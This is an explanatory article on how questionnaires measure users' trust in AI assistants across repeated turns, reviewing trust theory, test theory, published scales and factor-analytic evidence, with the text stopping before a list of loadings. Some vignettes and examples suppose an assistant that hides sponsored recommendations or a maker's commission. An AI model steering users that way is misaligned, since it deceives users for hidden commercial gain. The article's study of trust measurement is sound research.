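# Measuring how trust in an AI assistant changes: what trust scales can show when users answer them repeatedly

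## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance, and how a questionnaire measures them

Trust in an AI assistant is a user's willingness to depend on what it tells them or does for them when something is at stake. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires, in which users rate how far they agree with statements about the assistant, such as that it is competent or honest, often on a scale from 1 to 7. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) write that such scales became widely used for trust between people in the 1970s and 1980s, and that research on trust in machines followed as computers spread. Most of these questionnaires are used to compare people or systems after a single sitting. But a conversation with an assistant has many turns, and researchers can track how trust changes by asking the same user the same questions after each turn.

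Marta, a made-up user, is a freelance translator filling in her first tax return with an assistant's help. After every reply, she rates her trust in the assistant from 1 to 7. She asks whether she can deduct a new laptop, the assistant explains the rule correctly, and she gives a 6. She then asks for the filing deadline, gets a date that contradicts a letter from the tax office, and gives a 3. When she points out the mistake, the assistant apologises and supplies the right date, and she gives a 5.

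Marta's ratings of 6, 3 and 5 could mean that she trusted the assistant, lost that trust and regained most of it, but there are other explanations. The 3 could mean that she now thinks the assistant is bad at dates, or bad at tax, or that it made the date up, or it could just mean that she is annoyed. The 5 is even harder to interpret, because an apology and a date she already had in front of her give her almost no evidence about whether the next answer will be right. She may have learned something about the assistant's honesty, or been polite in return, or she might have given a 4 both times on another day.

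### Beliefs, willingness and behaviour

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The paper distinguishes trust from perceived trustworthiness, meaning the beliefs about the other party that make someone willing to trust. It also distinguishes trust from what the person then does, because the person takes on risk only by acting.

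*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on people working with machines, defines trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that another party, human or machine, will help a person achieve their aims when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, such as whether an operator switches on the autopilot. The review uses a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, a person's beliefs shape their trust, which in turn shapes their intention to rely on the other party.

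The two definitions don't quite agree. Lee and See count willingness as an intention, and they object that defining trust as willingness confuses it with other things that affect intentions, such as workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill. The difference affects how a question should be worded. "How likely is the next answer to be right?" is about a belief, while "Would you file your return based on this answer?" is about willingness, and Marta's reply will depend partly on how large the fine is. "How much do you trust the assistant?" could be about either, and she may not read it the same way every time. Still, both schemes separate beliefs, trust and behaviour, and most of what follows needs only that separation.

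Some philosophers doubt that a machine can be an object of trust at all. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) sets out the objection: to trust someone is to expect something of their motives or commitments, and an AI system has none, so talk of trusting it is a "category error". On this view people merely rely on machines, where "relying" means predicting from past performance. (In the rest of this discussion, reliance means only what the user does.) Mayer and colleagues' definition also requires that the truster see the other party as acting with volition. Manzini and colleagues answer that users often experience the relationship as one of trust even when they know they are dealing with a program, and that the systems are uncertain enough for the concept to apply. Users may also be trusting the developer through the product. For a questionnaire,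 the philosophical dispute is less pressing than the practical question of whom or what users have in mind when they answer.

### Trusting without relying, and the reverse

Suppose Marta is confident that the assistant would convert her foreign invoices correctly, and she is happy to let it. She still won't use it if she has to type in forty invoices first and her bank's app already does the conversion. Lee and See describe the same problem in industry, where operators who trust the automation and intend to use it sometimes lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit.

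Suppose it is eleven at night on the day of the deadline and the tax office's helpline has closed. Marta asks the assistant about an obscure box on the form, doubts the answer and copies it in anyway. Mayer and colleagues list a lack of alternatives among the reasons why people cooperate with someone they don't trust. Another reason is outside protection. If an accountant will check the whole return before it is filed, Marta risks very little by accepting a doubtful answer, but in a log of the answers she accepted, this would look like trust.

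Mayer and colleagues describe the link between trust and reliance as a threshold. A person takes a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. So reliance can change from one turn to the next while trust stays the same, because the second question has higher stakes. Trust can also fall considerably without changing behaviour, as long as it doesn't cross the threshold. A trust rating and a record of accepted answers therefore measure different things, and a mismatch between them doesn't by itself show that either is wrong.

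Kohn and colleagues sorted existing trust measures by the part of Mayer and colleagues' model that each one captures. They find six main components in the model, only one of which is trust. Behavioural measures capture risk-taking. Self-report can capture beliefs about trustworthiness, trust itself, or a person's general inclination to trust. Kohn and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate trust with related concepts.

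### Which beliefs, and where predictability goes

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed grounds for trust to three: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any gain to itself. Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. Lee and See adapted these for machines as performance (what the automation does), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it).

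| Belief | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | For Marta's assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Ability | Performance | It gets tax questions right |
| Integrity | Integrity | Process | It admits when it doesn't know |
| Benevolence | Benevolence | Purpose | It, or its maker, isn't steering her towards a paid product |
| Predictability | No factor of its own; consistency counts towards integrity | Performance in the text, process in the summary table | It will treat the next question as it treated this one |

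The match in the first row is good, but the others are looser than the table suggests. An algorithm can suit a task well without anyone calling it honest, and Lee and See note that automation has no intentions of its own, only those of its designers. They add that people may attribute motives to a machine as it takes on human traits such as speech. An assistant that apologises in fluent prose encourages this. Marta might answer an item about good intentions by thinking of the program at one prompt and of the company that sells it at the next.

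Predictability is the hardest quality to classify. Mayer and colleagues argue that it is not enough for trust, giving the example of a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news, so nobody brings any. They treat consistency as one of several influences on perceived integrity. Lee and See include predictability in their definition of performance, but their table classes one earlier author's "predictability" and another's "consistency" as process. Researchers could therefore count the same fall in perceived consistency as lost competence under Lee and See's definition or as lost integrity under Mayer and colleagues' scheme.

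There is also evidence that predictability matters more for machines than the boss example suggests. Lee and See cite experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant error, because operators could learn to work around the constant one. If Marta worked out that the assistant always gives last year's dates, the same reply could raise her rating of its predictability and lower her rating of its competence.

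The mix of beliefs behind an overall rating may also change, so a user who answers 5 at the start of a conversation and 5 an hour later may have different beliefs each time. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because a newcomer can hear about it from others, and that benevolence matters more as the two parties deal with each other. The order can be different with automation. Lee and See describe a study in which operators first had faith in the system, because they had read a description of its purpose, and later developed a sense of its dependability and predictability. They conclude that the order depends on what information people have.

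### A trusting person and a trusted assistant

Some people trust more readily than others, whoever or whatever they are dealing with. Mayer and colleagues call this the propensity to trust and treat it as a stable trait. It should matter most before a person knows anything about the other party. The psychologist Julian Rotter's classic scale for it includes items about whether parents usually keep their promises, which have nothing to do with any particular assistant.

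If Marta had given a rating before her first question, it would have mainly reflected this trait and what she had read or heard about chatbots. Kohn and colleagues note that the trait's influence weakens as people gain experience. Because the trait is stable, it can't explain why Marta's rating fell from 6 to 3, though it may well explain why another user started at 4. But it could affect how far a rating moves. Lee and See report studies in which some people's trust closely followed the machine's capability and other people's hardly changed.

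Trusting this assistant also means trusting it to do a particular thing. Mayer and colleagues say that the question "Do you trust them?" needs the addition "trust them to do what?" Marta gave her 6 after a question about deductions and her 3 after a question about a date. If she was rating how well the assistant handles each topic, she may not have changed her mind between the two ratings.

### What a score contains

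Nobody can observe Marta's trust directly. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, call such a quantity a latent variable: researchers infer it from something they can observe, in this case her ratings. Each question or statement she rates is an item. With several items, the researcher usually adds up the answers or averages them. The standard starting point for thinking about the result is classical test theory, which splits a score into two parts:

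observed score = true score + error, or X = T + E

OnlineStatBook's *True Score* defines a true score as roughly the mean a person would get over thousands of parallel forms of a test, with no practice or fatigue effects. The word "true" is misleading because this repeatable part of the score may reflect something other than trust. If Marta always adds a point because the assistant is courteous, that point is part of T, while an error caused by her thumb slipping on the screen is part of E.

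Reliability is the share of the differences between scores that comes from T:

reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

If users' true scores in one group have a variance of 1.2 and the error variance is 0.3, reliability is 1.2 / 1.5, or 0.8. In a second group, whose members all trust the assistant about equally, the true variance might be only 0.3. The questionnaire and the size of the error are the same, but reliability drops to 0.5. A reliability figure therefore describes the scores of a particular group, and it can be high mainly because the people in that group differ a lot. It also depends on what the researcher compares. For Rotter's scale, Lee and See quote 0.76 for agreement among items in one sitting and 0.56 for agreement between two sittings seven months apart.

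Validity, unlike reliability, is about whether the score reflects what the researcher wants to measure. Items that actually captured how much Marta likes the assistant's manners could be highly reliable, and their score would rise after the apology, but they would be a poor measure of trust.

Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2025) stress in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* that, in classical test theory, each item has its own true score and could in principle measure something different. The assumption that one latent variable underlies all the answers belongs to other models, which researchers can test against data. Sijtsma and colleagues show that, under many of those models, the sum of the item scores puts people in about the right order on the latent variable. This supports using the sum to order people, but using it to order moments in one person's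 conversation needs further argument.

The answers may also have no single common cause. Sijtsma and colleagues discuss network models, in which the responses affect one another. For instance, insomnia causes fatigue, without an underlying "depression" causing both. Trust could plausibly work like this. The wrong date lowers Marta's opinion of the assistant's competence, which makes her wonder whether it was bluffing, a doubt about its integrity. The total would still be useful, but as a summary of the overall state, like a stock market index.

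Repeated questions put the idea of a true score under particular strain, because people remember what they said. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld dealt with this by a thought experiment. Ask a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, wash his brain, ask him again, and carry on many times. The proportion of favourable answers is his true score. Marta keeps her memory between prompts, and she has also seen a new reply, so her second rating is not a repeat of the first in the required sense. The difference between them is

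X₂ − X₁ = (T₂ − T₁) + (E₂ − E₁)

and two ratings alone can't tell a researcher how much of the movement belongs to each bracket. Even the first bracket contains more than trust if, say, Marta has come to use the scale differently.

### Calibrated trust and calibrated self-report

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See also define two properties that are relevant when users rate their trust after every turn. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows capability from moment to moment, rather than reflecting only its long-run level.

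Manzini and colleagues argue that justified trust in an assistant depends on alignment as well as competence. Alignment here means how well the interests and values of the assistant and its developer fit the user's. Correct tax answers, however many, can't show whether Marta is right about the developer's motives. Manzini and colleagues also distinguish trust that is reasonable given the user's evidence from trust in something that deserves it. A high rating after one good answer about a laptop might be reasonable given that evidence but still higher than the assistant deserves.

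A self-report is well calibrated if it matches what the user really expects, whether or not that expectation is correct. Suppose the assistant gets 70 per cent of tax questions right. Another user, Jonas, expects it to be right 95 per cent of the time and tells a researcher so. His report is accurate, but he trusts the assistant too much. Marta correctly expects 70 per cent but says 40, because she is still annoyed about the deadline or because she feels that a sensible person ought to sound wary of chatbots.

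A researcher who compares only the reports with the assistant's accuracy will correctly find overtrust in Jonas but will mistakenly find distrust in Marta. The researcher might then try to raise Marta's trust, which would make it too high. The opposite mistake, missing real overtrust, is harder to notice, because a user who expects 95 per cent but cautiously reports 70 would look perfectly calibrated.

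## The main trust scales and what they ask

Marta's single rating from 1 to 7 is typical of how researchers measure trust in machines. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most commonly use a questionnaire they wrote themselves, often with a single item such as "To what degree do you trust this system?" The alternative is a published scale, a fixed set of items that its makers have tested on a sample of people. Most of the well-known scales are older than today's chatbots, and their items refer to managers, office software, automated machinery or robots.

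### Scales for managers and software

Roger Mayer and James Davis published a questionnaire in 1999 based on a model they had proposed with David Schoorman four years earlier. It has separate items for ability, benevolence, integrity, trust and the general propensity to trust. Employees of a manufacturing firm rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with statements such as "Top management is very capable of performing its job" and "Top management has a strong sense of justice". The employees answered more than once because Mayer and Davis wanted to know whether a new appraisal system would raise trust. The questionnaire has therefore been used repeatedly, but at intervals of months rather than minutes.

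Kohn and colleagues report that automation researchers have mainly used the trust and trustworthiness items, often adapting them. The item about being capable is easy to adapt to an AI assistant, but it is less clear how a user such as Marta would interpret the item about having a strong sense of justice.

Harrison McKnight and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2011 scale for trust in a specific technology. They reasoned that technology has no will or intentions, so they replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with functionality, reliability and helpfulness. Students rated items such as "Excel is a very reliable piece of software" on a seven-point scale of agreement. *Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) reports that each dimension has three or four items and that Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of how closely items agree within one sitting, is above 0.9 out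 of a maximum of 1. Leaving out honesty makes sense for a spreadsheet, which can't deceive anyone, but less sense for an assistant that might steer Marta towards its maker's paid product.

Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor designed their scale, published in 2000, for computer systems that help people make decisions. They found their themes with the nominal group technique, in which people write down ideas alone before discussing and ranking them together. The scale has 25 items, five each for understandability, technical competence, reliability, faith and personal attachment. People rate their agreement with statements such as "I know what will happen the next time I use the system". Larasati and colleagues report an alpha above 0.94 but poor criterion-related validity, meaning the scores agreed poorly with an outside measure.

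Personal attachment fits less well with trust than the other things these scales measure, because a user could miss a convenient assistant that they would never trust with a tax question. When Larasati and colleagues asked 53 people to rate the importance of 18 statements about a medical app, the statement about feeling a sense of loss without it was rated lowest, with a mean of 3.0 out of 7.

### Jian's twelve items

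The most widely used scale with a named source is the one Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in a journal in 2000. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) had already described its development in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They objected that existing questionnaires were based on their creators' theories, and started instead from the words people associate with trust.

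Seven graduate students of English or linguistics judged which of 138 words related to trust, and their written descriptions of trust and distrust yielded more words. Then 120 students rated how closely 96 words related to trust or to distrust. The two sets of ratings had a strong negative correlation (about −0.95), so the researchers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. This finding concerns the meaning of words, and later analyses of people's answers to the finished items have tended to separate trust from distrust. Finally, 30 students rated the similarity of every pair from a list of 30 words, 435 pairs in all. A cluster analysis grouped the words that the students had rated as similar, and the researchers wrote twelve statements to represent the groups.

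People answer each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system has integrity" and "I can trust the system". "The system is reliable" represents a group of words that includes not only reliability but also honesty, friendship and love. Predictability was on the original word list but does not appear in any of the final statements.

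None of the participants used a machine in this work. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and suggested testing it by making an automated system worse and checking whether people's use of it and their ratings both fell. The HRI Scale Database, an expert-reviewed catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, gives the scale's development a score of 46 per cent. Its reviewers point out that the participants judged words, that the paper doesn't explain how the words became statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements.

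*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The negative items may contribute to this skew. Suppose Jonas has no opinion about an assistant and gives all seven positive statements the midpoint, 4. He also has no reason to think it deceptive, underhanded or harmful, so he gives the five negative statements a 1. Researchers reverse the negative items before averaging, which turns each 1 into a 7, so Jonas's score is (7 × 4 + 5 × 7) / 12, or 5.25. This score suggests that he is fairly trusting, although he has reported only a lack of suspicion.

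A constant bias matters less for measuring change, because it cancels out when a researcher subtracts one score from another. But it leaves less room for scores to rise. Jonas's five negative items are already at their limit, so good experiences can raise his score only through the other seven. His rating of one of these, "I am familiar with the system", should rise as he keeps using the assistant, whatever he thinks of it. If that rating rises from 4 to 7 and nothing else changes, his average rises by a quarter of a point.

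### Cars and robots

Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation scale, published in 2019, has 19 items. He wrote 57 to fit the theories of Mayer and colleagues and of Lee and See, and cut most of them after an online study. He then tested the scale on automated driving, using a five-point agreement scale. The items listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) include "The system reacts unpredictably" and "The developers are trustworthy". The first makes this one of the few scales with a direct question about predictability. The wording of the second makes it clear to respondents that they are rating the people behind the assistant, not the program.

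Some of Körber's items can hardly change during a conversation, which is a drawback for repeated use. "I already know similar systems" is about Marta's past, and "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems" is about automation in general. If a researcher averages all 19 items, items like these will dilute any real change in the rest. Kohn and colleagues note that the subscales can be used separately, and that some studies have used only the ones for reliability and trust.

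Kristin Schaefer's scale for robots has a different answer format. People estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, "function successfully" or "act consistently". Schaefer designed the scale for use before and after people interact with a robot. Kohn and colleagues consider a 14-item version more suitable for automation without a body. Percentages are useful for studying calibration because researchers can compare them with the assistant's actual record. If a user expects correct information 70 per cent of the time, a researcher can check how often the assistant is correct. The format suits competence and predictability better than integrity, because most people wouldn't call an assistant 90 per cent honest if it deceived its user one time in ten.

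Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle built the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, also for robots, from people's judgements about which trust-related words belong together. People rate 16 short items from 0 to 7, including "predictable", "skilled", "sincere" and "has integrity". Half the items concern performance and half concern morality, and people can skip any that don't seem to apply to a machine. Kohn and colleagues report that its creators see performance as central to trust in automation and the moral items as a better match for robots. In this respect, an assistant that chats and apologises is arguably more like a robot than an autopilot.

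### Scales written for AI

Larasati and colleagues developed a scale for people with no expertise in AI, focusing on medical software. They took six themes from earlier research and added two more based on a focus group of eight people: the credibility of the institution behind the system and the user's control over the system. Seven experts rated 40 draft items, and the researchers kept 16, two for each theme. They then asked nine laypeople to explain every item in their own words.

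These interviews showed that people can misread an item or interpret it in different ways. One item was about whether the system uses "appropriate methods". Different people took this to mean ethical methods, methods that get the job done, the methods a human professional would use, or taking data without permission. Most of them thought of lifestyle when they read "style", and one person thought of food when they read "vendors". The researchers changed some of the wording, but "appropriate methods" is still in the final version.

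For the main test, 300 people watched a two-minute video about a health app and rated their agreement with the 16 statements on a seven-point scale. Alpha for the whole scale was 0.95. In a second survey, people tried prototypes of AI health tools, and the researchers compared ratings that the same people gave 30 minutes to an hour apart. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if everyone gave identical answers both times, was 0.74. Few other trust scales have been retested over an interval this close to the length of a conversation.

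In one item, on predictability, users rate whether the system "responds the same way under the same conditions at different times". That is a demanding standard for a language model, which can word its answer differently each time. Another item is "I believe in the AI system rather than myself", which applies when users are unsure of the result. No item is about honesty. Larasati and colleagues replaced benevolence with helpfulness, for the same reason McKnight did. Some items contain two claims, such as one that combines the system suiting the user's preference with the user feeling a sense of loss if it were gone. If Marta's answer to that item fell, nobody could tell which claim she had changed her mind about.

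Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues developed the PT-LLM-8 specifically for language models (*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*). It has eight items, one for each of eight themes taken from TrustLLM, a framework for evaluating the models themselves. Every item begins "I trust my primary LLM will" and ends with a phrase such as "provide unbiased and fair responses" or "avoid generating harmful or dangerous content". People answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The researchers tested the scale once, on 752 people in the United Kingdom who used a language model almost daily or relied on one heavily, and alpha was 0.90.

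The paper suggests using the scale to monitor changes over time. The scale seems better suited to months than to minutes, because its items are about the model a person uses most, and several concern matters that a single conversation hardly touches. Marta can't learn from her three exchanges how securely the company stores her data, for example. The truthfulness item asks about information that is "factually accurate and reliable", which is a question about competence. If Marta decided that the assistant had bluffed about the deadline, she couldn't report that directly on any item.

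The scales differ most in whether they cover integrity:

| Scale | Competence | Integrity | Benevolence | Predictability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mayer and Davis | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence | Consistency, as part of integrity |
| McKnight and colleagues | Functionality | None | Helpfulness | Reliability |
| Madsen and Gregor | Technical competence | None | None | Reliability, understandability |
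| Jian and colleagues | "Reliable", "dependable" | "Deceptive", "has integrity" | Harmful outcomes, loosely | None by name |
| Körber | Reliability | None for the system itself | Developers' intentions | "Reacts unpredictably" |
| Schaefer, 14 items | "Function successfully" | None | None | "Act consistently" |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | "Skilled" | "Sincere", "has integrity" | None | "Predictable" |
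| Larasati and colleagues | Technical competence | None | Helpfulness | Same response under the same conditions |
| PT-LLM-8 | Accuracy, range of topics | Fairness | Safety and privacy, loosely | None by name |

### Altered wording

Researchers often change a scale before using it. Larasati and colleagues report that half of the papers on trust between people and AI modified a questionnaire made for another kind of system without testing the new version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification*, a 2025 paper about Jian's scale, warns that changing parts of a validated measure can easily undermine its validity. Newer studies don't share a standard set of items. Akyurt (2026), in *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, sorted 263 items from 63 studies published since 2023 into performance, benevolence, integrity and overall trust.

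Some wording changes are probably harmless, such as replacing "the system" with "the AI assistant". Others change what people are rating. For example, a researcher who wants a rating after every turn might change "I can trust the assistant" to "I can trust this answer". After the wrong deadline, Marta could reasonably give the answer a 1 and the assistant a 5. Ratings of single answers will also vary more than ratings of the assistant, because some answers are better than others. Evidence for the original item doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

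### A three-item version of Jian's scale

Twelve items are too many to answer after every reply, so McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) made a three-item version in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In four online studies, American participants read a short description of an experience with an AI system and then rated their trust in the system.

The first two studies each tested all twelve items on 270 people. Study 1 used vignettes about a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app and a virtual assistant that helps the user choose a phone plan, and varied whether the system had performed well or badly. In the bad version of the phone vignette, the assistant's top choice had poor reception and too little data, and the user was stuck with it for six months. Study 2 varied integrity instead and replaced the medical app with a flight-booking app. In the dishonest version of its phone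 vignette, the assistant put sponsored plans first without saying so.

Trust was higher after the good version every time. Cohen's d (the gap between two group means divided by the standard deviation) ranged from 1.6 to 1.9 for performance and from 1.5 to 2.5 for integrity. These are very large effects, but the good and bad versions were also very different, and six months with a bad phone contract is a much bigger event than a single wrong date.

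To choose the items, McGrath and colleagues compared all twelve on four statistics:

- how strongly the item correlated with the total of the others
- the scale's alpha without the item
- the average correlation among the remaining items
- how well the item predicted people's intention to use the system

The items about trusting the system, feeling confident in it and finding it reliable most often had the highest correlations with the total score. The familiarity item had the lowest, at 0.33 to 0.39.

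Studies 3 and 4, with 182 and 180 people, used only the phone-plan assistant. Each participant read one version of the story and answered either the long form or the short form.

| What the story varied | Form | Mean, bad version | Mean, good version | Cohen's d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | 12 items | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| Performance | 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |
| Integrity | 12 items | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 |
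| Integrity | 3 items | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 |

The short form separated the good and bad versions at least as well as the long form. With about 45 people in each group, the gap between 1.6 and 2.1 could easily be chance, so there is no firm evidence that the short form does better. Short-form scores also predicted people's intentions to follow the assistant's recommendation about as well as long-form scores did. McGrath and colleagues didn't measure people's behavior, and they call for studies that do.

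Alpha for the short form was 0.97, against 0.95 for all twelve items. This sounds like an improvement, but Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, advise keeping alpha below 0.95, because a higher value suggests that the items are redundant. Alpha also tends to rise with the number of items, so 0.97 from only three is remarkable. If the items vary about equally, their average correlation r follows from alpha and the number of items k:

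r = alpha / (k − (k − 1) × alpha) = 0.97 / (3 − 2 × 0.97) ≈ 0.92

By the same formula, the average correlation in the twelve-item version is about 0.61. The three items in the short form are close to being the same question, so they add little separate information, though averaging them can still reduce the effect of an accidental answer. Part of the agreement between items also comes from the study design, because half of the participants had read about a good assistant and half about a bad one. People who differ that much will produce a high alpha on almost any sensible set of items.

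McGrath and colleagues recommend the short form for tracking trust over time, but each participant in their studies rated trust only once. The results show that the three items can distinguish people who have read about a good assistant from people who have read about a bad one. The studies contain no data on whether the items can track Marta's trust through ten replies.

The final three items don't include "The system has integrity" or any of the items about deception. Short-form scores still fell sharply when the assistant hid its sponsorship. McGrath and colleagues conclude from the selection of items that performance comes first when users judge whether to trust an AI.

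The selection procedure gives limited support for this. It favours items that resemble the rest of the scale, so it would rate an integrity item as weak if that item carried information of its own. Also, two of the three items it kept aren't specifically about performance. People can lose confidence in an assistant because it makes mistakes or because it is dishonest, and both will lower their answer to "I can trust the AI assistant". Even "reliable" may cover honesty for some people, as Jian's word groups suggest.

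The story also combines dishonesty with a poor result, because the user who saw the sponsored plans first paid more than necessary. Someone who cared only about results would have had good reason to rate this assistant lower. A cleaner test would have the assistant conceal the sponsorship when the sponsored plan was the best one available. If short-form scores still fell, poor results couldn't be the explanation.

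Suppose Marta learns that her assistant recommended a paid filing service without mentioning that the assistant's maker earns a commission. Her short-form score would probably fall, just as it would if the assistant had given her a wrong deadline. The three items are enough for a researcher who only needs to know that her trust has dropped. To find out whether she now doubts the assistant's honesty or its knowledge of tax, the researcher would have to add back at least one integrity item.

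## Whether competence, integrity, benevolence and predictability can be told apart

An integrity item is useful only if users answer it by thinking about honesty. A user might instead form a single overall impression of the assistant and answer every item from that. Her integrity rating would then fall after the assistant gave her a wrong deadline, and her competence rating would fall after she learned of a hidden commission. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies in which many people answer the same items once and researchers examine which answers correlate.

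### How to read a factor analysis

Suppose 500 people rate an assistant on "skilled", "accurate", "sincere" and "honest". People who rate it highly on "skilled" also tend to rate it highly on "accurate", and the same is true of "sincere" and "honest", but someone's rating for "skilled" barely helps predict their rating for "sincere". Two separate beliefs would explain this pattern, whereas one would be enough if all four ratings rose and fell together.

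Factor analysis applies this reasoning to many items at once, looking for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations among the items. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor, where 0 means no link and values near 1 mean a very close one. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher uses the data to estimate how many factors there are. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides in advance which items belong to which factor and checks how well that model reproduces the observed correlations. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which should be about 0.95 or higher, and the RMSEA, which measures misfit and should be below about 0.06.

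A model with separate factors can fit well even when the factors are almost identical. Researchers therefore also check discriminant validity, which is whether measures of supposedly different things give different results. The most informative number is the latent correlation, which estimates how strongly two factors would correlate without measurement error. If this correlation were 1, both factors would rank everyone in the same order. Many researchers become concerned when it is above roughly 0.85 or 0.90.

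Researchers can't tell from a high correlation alone what caused it. People may be answering from a general impression, or they may have noticed that assistants that are good in one respect tend to be good in others. They may also know too little about the assistant to have separate opinions about each quality.

### One general impression of a boss

In a 2022 study, 484 American employees rated their supervisors on 17 items from Mayer and Davis's questionnaire and 11 from a scale by Daniel McAllister, which separates trust based on evidence from trust based on emotional bonds. A single-factor model fitted badly (CFI 0.80), and a model with separate factors for ability, benevolence and integrity fitted only somewhat better (0.85). A bifactor model, in which every item reflects a general factor and one of three narrower factors, fitted best (0.92). Bifactor models are flexible and often fit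 well, so the better fit is weak evidence by itself. But the general factor also accounted for 76 per cent of the variance the items shared, compared with 4 per cent for ability, 10 for benevolence and 8 for integrity.

The researchers concluded that people mostly answer such items by reporting how trustworthy they find their boss overall. They also found reason to keep the narrower factors. The general factor explained 34 per cent of the variance in employees' willingness to trust the boss, and adding the three narrower factors raised this to 53 per cent. The general factor explained almost none of the variance in employees' reports of their own misconduct at work, while the narrower factors, mainly integrity, explained 43 per cent.

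That may be weaker evidence for integrity as a separate belief than it looks, because the "integrity" factor could partly be a factor for negative wording. Only two of the ten items assigned to it had a substantial loading, and they were the only two negatively worded items in the set. One was about the boss's behaviour being "not very consistent", and the other was about people wanting to monitor the boss more closely if they knew more. Employees who agreed with these items also admitted to more misconduct, which is what one would expect if some people agreed with almost any statement or clicked carelessly.

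### Benevolence and integrity in ratings of AI

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot that argued against their views. Before the debate, participants read a paragraph presenting the chatbot as a new American or Chinese model and rated their trust in it on eleven items. The researchers compared a three-factor model (competence, benevolence and integrity) with a two-factor model that merged benevolence and integrity. The two fitted almost equally well (CFI 0.957 and 0.955). The latent correlation between benevolence and integrity was 0.966, so they merged these factors into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate as "functionality trust".

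Participants rated the chatbot before talking to it. They had read that it was state-of-the-art and which country it came from, but nothing that would let them judge its honesty separately from its goodwill. The 0.966 may therefore reflect first impressions more than what users think after an hour of asking tax questions.

People with real experience of AI also gave answers in which the two went together. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, started with 72 items, surveyed 1,546 people in China and the United States, and tested the resulting 22-item scale on another 1,426. They found four factors:

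- competence
- benevolence and integrity together
- affective trust, which includes items about warmth and friendship
- perceived risk

The combined benevolence and integrity factor correlated at 0.66 with competence, which leaves plenty of room for the two to differ.

The names of these factors describe their items only loosely. The benevolence and integrity factor has five items, including ones about being able to confide in the AI and about the AI not criticising the user in front of others, but none about telling the truth. "The AI is deceptive" belongs to perceived risk. "My needs and desires are very important to AI" belongs to affective trust, although it is nearly word for word a benevolence item from Mayer and Davis. Sun and colleagues therefore didn't really test whether users can tell honesty from goodwill, because the merged factor contains so little about honesty.

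Two other studies found more separation. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), 270 people rated an AI assistant built into an online platform. Ability, benevolence and integrity formed separate factors in a model that fitted well (CFI 0.968). The study measured overlap between the scales with the HTMT ratio, which compares correlations between items from different scales with correlations between items from the same scale and can be read much like a latent correlation. The highest ratio for any pair was 0.676, between ability and integrity, so benevolence and integrity overlapped no more than that.

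Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, found something similar for integrity. They had 168 people read conversations with a chatbot about Wi-Fi trouble and a personal conflict, and rate the chatbot on the researchers' own adjectives and the moral items from Ullman and Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. Words such as "ethical", "principled" and "has integrity" mostly formed a separate factor from those for competence and emotional warmth.

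A latent correlation of 0.966 and a ratio below 0.68 are too far apart for noise to explain the difference. The results probably differ because the studies used different items and gave people different amounts of information. People may still be able to distinguish benevolence from integrity in an AI, but a researcher can't assume that a particular questionnaire has captured the distinction. The evidence for treating competence as distinct is stronger, since Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* all separated it from beliefs about motives and honesty.

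### Predictability has rarely had a fair test

None of these studies found a separate factor for predictability. The most direct evidence comes from an earlier stage of the work by Shang and colleagues. They gave 151 people short descriptions of a human or AI agent, such as a study tutor or a self-driving taxi, and had them rate it on 33 pairs of opposite adjectives. The ratings formed two factors, which the researchers called cognitive and affective trust. Four of the items on the cognitive factor had these loadings:

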